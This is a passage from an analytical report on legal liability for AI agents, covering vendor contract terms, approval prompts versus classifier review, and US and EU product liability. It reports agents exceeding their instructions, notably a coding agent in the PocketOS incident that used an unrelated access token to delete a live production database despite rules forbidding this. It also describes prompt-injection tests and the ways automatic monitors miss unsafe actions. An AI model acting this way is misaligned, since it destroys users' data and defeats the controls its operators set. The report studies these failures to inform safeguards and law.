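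This division has an economic rationale. Only the model vendor knows what was in its training data, so it can prevent many copyright claims at the lowest cost. The deployer decides which bank account the agent can reach. But this doesn't explain why vendors accept no liability for other failures that they are better placed to prevent. A deployer can't retrain a model that follows instructions hidden in a forged email, yet the deployer bears the resulting loss.

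Customers also indemnify vendors, and these indemnities can cover an agent's mistakes. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a company that builds an application on the API must cover third-party claims against OpenAI related to that application, and the liability cap doesn't apply. If a startup's invoice agent leaked a stranger's bank details and the stranger sued OpenAI, the startup might owe OpenAI the full cost of the lawsuit, while OpenAI would owe the startup no more than a year's fees. Anthropic's business customers have a narrower duty, also uncapped, to cover claims related to data they supplied or to uses that broke Anthropic's rules.

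A wider survey suggests that many vendors offer less than this. State of AI, an online reference page, cites March 2025 figures from the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX center. In those figures, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, but only 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity, and 17% of AI contracts promised that the product would match its documentation. The figures are best treated as rough because they are secondhand and the page wrongly gives Anthropic's consumer cap as its business cap. They also predate most of the agents now on sale.

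### Terms that limit what an agent may do

All the clauses so far move losses. Others forbid certain uses, and can reduce autonomy if customers obey them or the vendor enforces them.

xAI's consumer terms offered a clear example. xAI's *Terms of Service* banned "high-stakes automated decisions" affecting a person's safety, rights or well-being, such as decisions about credit, employment, housing or medical care. Loyal Agents found the ban still in place in the version of April 10, 2026. Because it applied to automated decisions, a customer could presumably comply by having a person decide with Grok's help. In SpaceXSI's October 2026 terms, the passage on what users cannot do is shorter. It bans illegal, harmful or abusive activity and refers users to a separate acceptable use policy.

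OpenAI's consumer terms are stricter on the same subject. Users may not use output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, with no exception for decisions that a human reviews. The clause therefore rules out the task instead of lowering the agent's autonomy. Anthropic's clause on securities works in much the same way.

Such bans work only if vendors enforce them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes users prompting Grok to undress women in photographs without their consent, and reports that little had happened to stop this even though xAI had said it would suspend people who did it. A ban on automated hiring decisions would be even harder to enforce, because a vendor can recognize a sexualized image but may have no way to tell whether anyone read an agent's ranking of job applicants before the rejections went out. The ban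 can still help the vendor if a rejected applicant sues, because the vendor can point out that its customer broke the rules and, under several of these contracts, ask that customer to pay.

Anthropic enforced a restriction on agents in 2026, though probably not out of fear of liability. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes a clarification of Anthropic's terms that took effect on February 18. It barred people from connecting their consumer subscriptions to third-party agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and manage workflows. Anthropic urged them to use API keys instead. Its consumer terms already prohibited most automated access without an API key.

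AI Hackers, a website for developers, interprets the restrictions as a way of moving heavy automated use onto metered pricing or into Anthropic's own Claude Code. This is commercially plausible because an agent that runs all day can use far more computing power than a flat monthly fee pays for. Both websites are minor outlets, but Anthropic's contracts support the cost explanation. A user who switches to an API key moves from the consumer terms to the business terms, which set a higher cap on Anthropic's liability and include a copyright indemnity. A company trying to reduce its liability would be unlikely to move its riskiest users to those terms. OpenClaw can also still do everything it did before the switch, though heavy users pay more.

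### Vendors that accept more

Large customers can negotiate the published terms, while a small business that signs up online gets the standard ones. Anthropic's business terms allow for changes that both sides sign, and xAI's let an order form override the standard agreement if it does so expressly. A bank that spends millions on an agent can ask for a liability cap of several years' fees, or for separate cover for data breaches. These deals are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often vendors agree to cover an agent's mistakes.

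Raising the cap gives the vendor a reason to reduce errors only if the new cap exceeds the losses that would remain after the reduction. With the unreviewed invoice agent, a cap of $60,000 gave the vendor no reason to halve the agent's 120 errors a year. If a customer negotiated the cap up to $240,000, the vendor would still expect to pay the full amount whether or not it halved the errors, because even 60 errors cost $300,000. The vendor would start to save money by halving the errors only if the cap were above $300,000.

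Loyal Agents points out that an agent vendor can accept duties toward its own customers even if the company that supplies its model doesn't. ElevenLabs, for example, has moved in this direction with its insured voice agent. But if a model update causes thousands of errors, an agent vendor that guarantees its product owes its customers under the guarantee and can recover at most a year's fees from the model vendor. That risk gives agent vendors a reason to guarantee only narrow tasks, limit what their agents can access, or buy insurance.

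Some sellers, by contrast, extend the model vendors' approach to shopping. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that the retailer Target changed its terms before launching an assistant based on Gemini. If a customer lets the assistant act for them, its purchases count as "transactions authorized by you". US law generally limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but a shopper who has agreed in advance that the assistant's purchases are authorized could find that protection harder to use.

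### When courts won't enforce the terms

The vendors acknowledge that some of these clauses may be unenforceable. They limit liability only as far as the law permits, and Anthropic's consumer terms warn that some jurisdictions do not allow such disclaimers. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI have separate terms or supplements for European consumers.

California law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for most American customers. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud, willful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also voids clauses that only limit damages for willful injury. California courts have also refused to enforce advance releases from liability for gross negligence. But they generally let businesses limit liability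 for ordinary negligence and breach of contract, and most claims about a faulty agent would be of those two kinds. A deployer that lost $80,000 because of a faulty agent should therefore expect a court to enforce the vendor's cap on damages.

Consumers have more protection. A court can refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable if it is unfairly one-sided and the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate it. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that excuse a company from liability for performing its contract badly. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test and bars companies from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. British businesses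 have some protection too, because many exclusions in standard contracts must be reasonable.

Other laws apply to mistaken orders whatever the contract says. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers AI agents' purchases, including mistaken ones. Under one of its rules, a person who makes an error while dealing with a seller's automated system can cancel the transaction if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must act promptly and return the goods, and the seller can't remove this right by contract. This gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation step. However, the rule fits a shopper's own typing error, such as entering 10 instead of 1, better than a decision by the shopper's agent to order ten.

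A term can also affect behavior without being tested in court. OpenAI's consumer terms require individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and they don't allow class actions. SpaceXSI also has users waive class actions. These terms, along with a liability cap that can be as low as $100, make small losses even less worth suing over. As a result, a cap that a court might reject can still save the vendor money, and few rulings will show other users whether such terms are enforceable.

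### Why the terms don't bind strangers

A stranger whose bank details were leaked never accepted the vendor's terms, so the liability cap and arbitration clause don't apply to them. The vendor must rely on tort law for its defenses, and in the EU, product liability law bars manufacturers from using a contract to avoid liability to injured people.

The terms can determine who ultimately pays. If a third party wins $200,000 from a model vendor, an indemnity may let the vendor recover that sum from the company that built or used the agent. That gives the company a strong reason to limit the agent's access to other people's data. But if the company has only $50,000, the vendor is left to pay the other $150,000. A vendor that sells to many small startups can't rely on their indemnities, so it has more reason than its contracts suggest to make the model itself safer.

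The stranger must still win the case, and may not know which company to sue. The terms help little, because the phrase "as between you and Anthropic" applies only between Anthropic and its customer. A court would look at what each company did, including how the vendor designed the agent and whether the deployer supervised it.

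## Does asking a person to approve each step shift liability or prevent harm?

Approval prompts stop some harmful actions, but people click through nearly every prompt, and automatic checks have caught far more harmful actions in vendors' own tests. The prompts also do little to shift liability by contract, because vendors' terms already make users responsible for an agent's actions, whether or not anyone approved them. During 2026, companies that sell coding agents came to rely less on human approval, mostly citing fatigue, speed and safety.

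### What agents do without asking

In early 2026, Claude Code asked the user for approval by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls that default "purposefully conservative" and says it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode, introduced as an alternative on March 24, uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to review actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without this review, while the classifier checks riskier steps such as shell commands and web requests. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

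Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the default for enterprise plans and for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. By November, Anthropic had moved them to auto mode too. One exception is organizations set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions still start with manual approval, although staff can switch.

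Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began with more freedom within a smaller area. In August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), it could already edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026), Codex has no network access by default and must ask before using the network, editing files outside that folder, or using a connected app's tool that the app labels as destructive. OpenAI added an automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026 but didn't make it the default. In September, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") still recommended asking a person for most tasks.

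The coding company Cursor added a similar reviewer in June. Its approval prompt included an already ticked box labeled "Enable Auto-review", so a user who clicked "Run" to approve one command also changed the setting for all later ones. Boudreaux, in *Run mode not respected*, complained that this violated users' consent. A Cursor employee replied that the box was "an intentional nudge", but conceded that its effect wasn't clear enough.

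When an agent shops online, approving the shop's website is a weaker check than approving the order, because the mistake may be in what the agent buys. Codex asks before it uses a new website unless the user has already allowed that site, according to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*. With Auto-review on, the reviewer can make that decision, but the user must still approve any desktop app before Codex can control it. These settings sort actions by type and destination, not by price, so a firm that wants a spending limit may do better to set one on the payment card or bank account.

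Some business agents ask for approval only before the most dangerous steps. Railway, which hosts software for other businesses, has an agent that manages customers' services and repairs failed updates. The agent holds every destructive operation until the customer has reviewed it. HubSpot's Breeze agents, by contrast, ask for approval by default but let customers turn this off.

### How often people say yes

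Anthropic's February 2026 study of its customers found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. But the most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Much of this steers the work and may do little to prevent accidents.

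People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. People cannot approve each step of work that an agent does while they sleep. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

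Users almost always agree when Claude Code asks for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and the August announcement reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge, and it comes once per task instead of every few minutes.

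### What reviewers catch

For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned a research company to run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

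Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to protect. An engineer in charge of a live database would probably do better. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with repeated prompts wearing people out.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report comparable tests at OpenAI.

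| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers using Claude Code | One planted command for each of 1,053 people | 13.6% |
| Claude Code's classifier | The same planted commands | 89% |
| Claude Code's classifier, earlier version | 52 real cases in which Anthropic employees' agents exceeded their instructions | 83% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 90.3% |

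Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The third has the most realistic cases, but there were few, and the classifier missed about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history.

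Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Another test covered instructions hidden in websites or files, the kind of attack in which a forged email tricks the invoice agent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the result is stronger evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the classifier stops them.

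The invoice example assumed that a clerk catches 80% of errors. A clerk who caught only 13.6% would prevent 68 cents of the $5 expected loss on each invoice, but the review would still cost $3. Review would have to catch at least 60% of errors to pay for itself. A clerk who knows the suppliers well may catch more errors in invoices than reviewers caught in shell commands. A firm that relies on approval could measure its clerk's catch rate by adding false invoices to the queue, as the research company did with dangerous commands.

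### When prompts lead people to remove them

A strict default can also leave an agent with less supervision than a looser one. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had set rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

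Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python". They argue that frustration with prompts leads people to switch off the protections or approve commands they don't understand. They propose confining the agent to a sandbox and reviewing only what leaves it. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer route in four of those seven cases and stops to ask a person in three. Auto-review's approval rate of about 99% can't be compared with the 97% for Claude Code's users, because it reflects decisions by an automatic reviewer, not by people.

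Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve each action carefully. It advises against using the mode as a substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a way to think about approvals that don't work. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a person in a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

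Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Elish accepts that they made mistakes, but argues that the focus on them obscured the roles of the plant's designers, managers and regulators.

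An approval prompt can put a user in a similar position. Anthropic says that its prompts required developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The text of a command may also omit information the user needs to judge it. Anthropic improved its classifier by adding information about whether code was going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A user who sees only the command might have to investigate both. Some users wouldn't understand what they found, and Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise among the reasons people approve commands blindly.

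People can catch some errors more easily than others. A clerk can see that a $50,000 bill from a stationery supplier is odd, but can't tell from a payment request that someone forged the email behind it. Requiring approval is fairer, and more likely to work, when the approver can see the error.

An approval click mainly creates evidence and doesn't determine who bears the loss under the vendor's terms. A vendor could use the approval log to argue that the user saw the command and agreed to it. A deployer facing a negligence claim could use the same log to show that it supervised the agent, although a record of 300 approvals in ten minutes might hurt its case. If the agent had no approval step, a third party it harmed might argue that leaving one out was a design defect.

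Auto mode can prevent harm without assigning blame fairly. Anthropic's classifier now makes many decisions that users used to make, so users have less control over each action but the same responsibility for it under the company's terms. They may be better off if the classifier prevents enough accidents, but they still have to pay for the ones it misses.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test version of its system. The agent hit a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It found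 an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with one request, which took nine seconds.

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings, and Crane says Cursor's own instructions also prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Both were text instructions to the model that no software enforced. Cursor did have enforceable settings, and a forum thread from that month, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists three: ask every time, run automatically in a sandbox (which Cursor recommended), or run everything. Crane doesn't say which one PocketOS used, or whether anyone saw the command before it ran.

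An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", which should alarm a developer who hadn't asked the agent to delete anything. But the command identified the volume only by a string of characters and didn't show that it held live data. Crane also didn't know that the token, which he had created to manage web domains, could delete a database. A developer on the fiftieth prompt of the day could easily have approved the command.

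Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, though Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious.

PocketOS and its customers suffered the immediate harm. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping to reconstruct the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account, but neither he nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation from any of the three vendors.

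Crane mostly faulted Cursor and Railway, and according to Tom's Hardware, Railway appeared to admit some culpability. PocketOS took little of the public blame, so it was not much of a moral crumple zone, but it still had to deal with the losses.

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions by programs. Crane had called for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. An undo period works even if nobody is paying attention when the agent makes its mistake, but it would do nothing about a leaked bank statement and often little about a payment to a fraudster.

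### The reasons vendors give

Anthropic's two detailed posts on auto mode justify it by citing approval fatigue, the risky ways people avoid prompts, and the test results. They also make a commercial case. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, and that the mode makes its models more practical for tasks lasting hours. Trębacz and colleagues likewise cite security and the productivity lost when agents wait for people. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* promises longer runs "with fewer interruptions". None of these explanations mentions liability.

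Of the vendors, Cursor comes closest. Its documentation suggests the Run Everything setting when "You accept the risk and want zero prompts." This is advice on choosing a setting, but it also tells users that they will bear the consequences.

The reasons for keeping prompts are similar. Anthropic said it delayed the change for enterprise customers so their administrators could review it. The exception for HIPAA organizations looks more like a response to law, though probably to the customers' health privacy duties rather than Anthropic's fear of a lawsuit.

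Vendors' silence about liability is weak evidence that it played no part, since a company's lawyers might not want its engineers to discuss legal risk in public. Anthropic's contracts are more informative. The company made auto mode the default in August without changing its consumer terms. If it had been relying on users' approvals to protect it from their claims, it would have had a reason to keep the prompts. It could remove them without losing that protection because the terms already provided it.

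Anthropic has also argued against legally requiring a person to approve every action, writing in its February study that such rules would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment supports it for coding. Anthropic cautions in the February study that software is unusually easy to test and review, and that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

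## When can an injured person sue the company that made the agent?

A person has the best chance of successfully suing an agent's maker if the agent causes bodily injury or damages private property. In the United States, a strict liability claim also depends on whether the court treats the agent as a product, and courts disagree about software. The EU has settled that question by statute for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Product liability law in both systems excludes most purely financial losses, so a deployer whose agent pays a fraudster usually has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

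### Is software a product in the US?

US product liability is mostly state law. Strict product liability claims require a product, while negligence claims can also concern a service. *From Dolls to Downloads*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes three usual complaints: a manufacturing defect, a design defect and a failure to warn. A software company's customers mostly get the same program, so claims about agents will mainly concern design and warnings.

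The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, plus other things distributed and used in a similar way. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. Software can be hard to classify because it often delivers words and images but also performs tasks.

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She could therefore bring product claims over the lack of age checks, for example. The court cited a Florida case in which the judge treated Lyft's app as a product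 after a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's distracting design.

The court made this ruling early in the case, on a motion to dismiss, when judges assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. It also let Garcia's negligence and failure-to-warn claims proceed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

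Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the technology behind the app. The case raised the question whether a model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, as AI Laws discusses in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*. The court let the claim against Google proceed too. On the same theory, someone injured by an agent could sue both the agent vendor and the company that made its model.

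Agents may be easier to classify than chatbots. An agent that deletes a folder or unlocks a door isn't expressing an idea, so its vendor would have more trouble arguing that the lawsuit is about words.

### What the later cases have decided

Goldman, a law professor, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope". Most later rulings on chatbots have been procedural. In February 2026, the California Superior Court coordinated lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had harmed users' mental health, in some cases contributing to their deaths (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported twelve cases, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)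 reported 33 by December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and coordinating the cases did not settle whether it is.

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of these cases, brings its design and warning claims under both strict liability and negligence. The family would therefore still have its negligence claims if the court decided that ChatGPT was a service rather than a product. OpenAI also disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times.

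In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another lawsuit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge found too little overlap with related state litigation to justify a pause. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

Plaintiffs can win without strict liability. In March 2026, for example, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to those features. If other courts treat agents the same way, plaintiffs will have to prove that the company was careless.

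Eight state attorneys general also filed separate complaints against OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), and California sued in November over attacks involving the company's agents. These complaints are still only allegations.

Vendors may argue that they couldn't have foreseen what an agent would do. OpenAI made a similar argument about a user in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument may be weaker for an agent's own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened, and concludes that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable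 risk. Blycha and colleagues are proposing a legal and technical system for controlling agents, so they have an interest in showing that the risk is serious, but the principle is well established.

California also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. The injured person must still prove their case, including causation.

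### Could a missing approval step be a design defect?

States use different tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. A design fails the consumer expectations test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and it fails the risk-benefit test if its risks outweigh its benefits. California lets plaintiffs use either test, but allows the consumer expectations test only for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. If a plaintiff there uses the risk-benefit test and shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to show that the maker could have reduced the risk by using a reasonable alternative design.

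Approval prompts are an obvious candidate for that alternative. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent was defective because it "did not require human approval for high-stakes actions". If an agent told to tidy a folder permanently deleted someone's family photos, the owner could argue that a prompt before each permanent deletion would have saved the photos, and could point to competing agents that include such a prompt.

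The vendor could reply that people approve almost every request. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Suppose the tidying agent destroys files in one task out of 10,000 and recovering them costs $500. The expected loss is then 5 cents a task. If users were as inattentive as those testers, an approval prompt would prevent less than a cent of that loss, and the time users spent answering it could easily be worth more than that.

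But the owner could propose another design, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days. If this cost 1 cent per task and saved 90% of the files, it would prevent 4.5 cents of loss per task without interrupting the user. A vendor could use the same experiment to defend an agent without prompts, but a plaintiff could use it against a vendor whose agent relies on prompts alone. The plaintiff could argue that automatic review was the safer design, because Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

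A vendor might also argue that it offered approval prompts and the customer turned them off. New York's highest court accepted a similar defense in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A bus company had chosen not to buy optional alarms that sound when a bus reverses, partly because of the noise in the neighborhood where it parked its buses. A reversing bus injured one of the company's drivers, who sued the manufacturer. The court held that a product isn't defective for lacking an optional safety feature if the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses and the buyer knows the product well, knows the feature is available and can weigh the risks.

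This defense would suit a vendor selling business agents to customers with IT departments. It would be weaker against a consumer who had never opened the settings menu, or a customer whose settings were changed by a pre-ticked box. The defense gives vendors a reason to offer safety features and explain them clearly, but less reason to make them compulsory.

An injured person can also sue for failure to warn, but must show that the vendor didn't give a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk and that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. *Garcia* notes that a plaintiff who didn't read the product's warning can't win this claim. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that vendors didn't disclose agents' security risks or the legal risks of letting agents enter other companies' systems. A vendor can often address such claims by adding a warning, without changing the agent. Under the Restatement,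 though, a warning doesn't replace a reasonable design change that would remove much of the risk.

### Why US product claims rarely cover lost money

A person harmed by a clearly defective agent may still have no product liability claim. Under the economic loss rule, people generally can't recover purely financial losses in product liability, though they can recover financial losses that result from an injury or from damage to property other than the product itself. If an agent controlling a heating system burst a pipe, the homeowner could seek the cost of repairs, but money the agent paid to the wrong plumber would be a purely financial loss.

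The U.S. Supreme Court explained the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which faulty turbines had damaged only themselves and the companies operating the ships had lost money. The Court left such losses to contract law because commercial parties can bargain over who bears them. The rule still applies to small businesses, even though the vendors' terms show that they may have no real chance to bargain.

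The rule can also prevent strangers who had no chance to negotiate a contract from recovering financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost income after a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of the area. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses in negligence. There are exceptions, for instance when the defendant had a special relationship with the plaintiff, but a traveler who lost a day's work because an agent deleted a car rental booking would probably recover nothing from the agent's vendor.

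Lost data is harder to classify because US law is unsettled on whether destroyed files count as damaged property or as a financial loss. The person whose photos disappeared might lose the case even after proving that the agent was defective, because a court could treat the photos as a financial loss.

### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, whether it runs on the customer's laptop or in the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, a distinction similar to the one in *Garcia*. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

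Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a company under the directive, because directives bind governments. The 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still covers products already on the market by the deadline.

An older agent can come under the new rules if its maker changes it substantially. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or raises the risk. An update that let a note-taking agent delete files might qualify, as might changes from an AI system's continuous learning.

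A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider factors such as its design, its foreseeable uses and its ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so an injured person couldn't prove a defect just by showing that a competitor's agent asks for approval.

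The directive also provides that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes predictable mistakes, such as those a machine operator makes through "lack of concentration". A user who approves the fiftieth prompt of the day without reading it makes a similar mistake. A vendor could still ask a court to reduce its liability because the user was at fault, but it would struggle to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable.

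Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defense isn't available if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Most agent vendors can update their products at any time, so they remain liable for many defects that arise after the sale. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. If hidden instructions on a website exploited a security flaw and made an agent wipe a home computer, the vendor couldn't avoid the victim's claim by blaming the attacker.

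A vendor can still avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge couldn't have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Vendors already test their agents against hidden instructions, so they would struggle to use this defense when an agent is vulnerable to them. Countries may also remove the defense in some cases.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs. The court presumes that the product was defective if the vendor fails to comply, if the agent did not meet a legal safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

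If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions, and good logs would help.

**Damage.** Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property other than the product itself, unless the owner used the property only for work. It also covers destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner used the data even partly for work. A freelancer's laptop is therefore covered if it is also used personally, but a photo library that includes pictures for clients is not.

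Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination aren't by themselves grounds for a claim. If an agent leaked a person's bank details, that person would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules.

Neither a contract nor national law can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive. A consumer who accepted a liability cap of $100 could still recover the full covered loss. If both the agent vendor and the model vendor are liable, the consumer can claim the whole amount from either, though the companies may divide the cost between themselves by contract. The model vendor can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the agent's overall design, for instance because the agent vendor gave the agent unrestricted access to the user's files.

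The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove claims based on fault, including for some kinds of harm that product liability doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims for financial loss therefore depend largely on contracts and national law. For example, French fault law allows such claims relatively freely, while German law generally limits them more strictly.

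### Two agents, two legal systems

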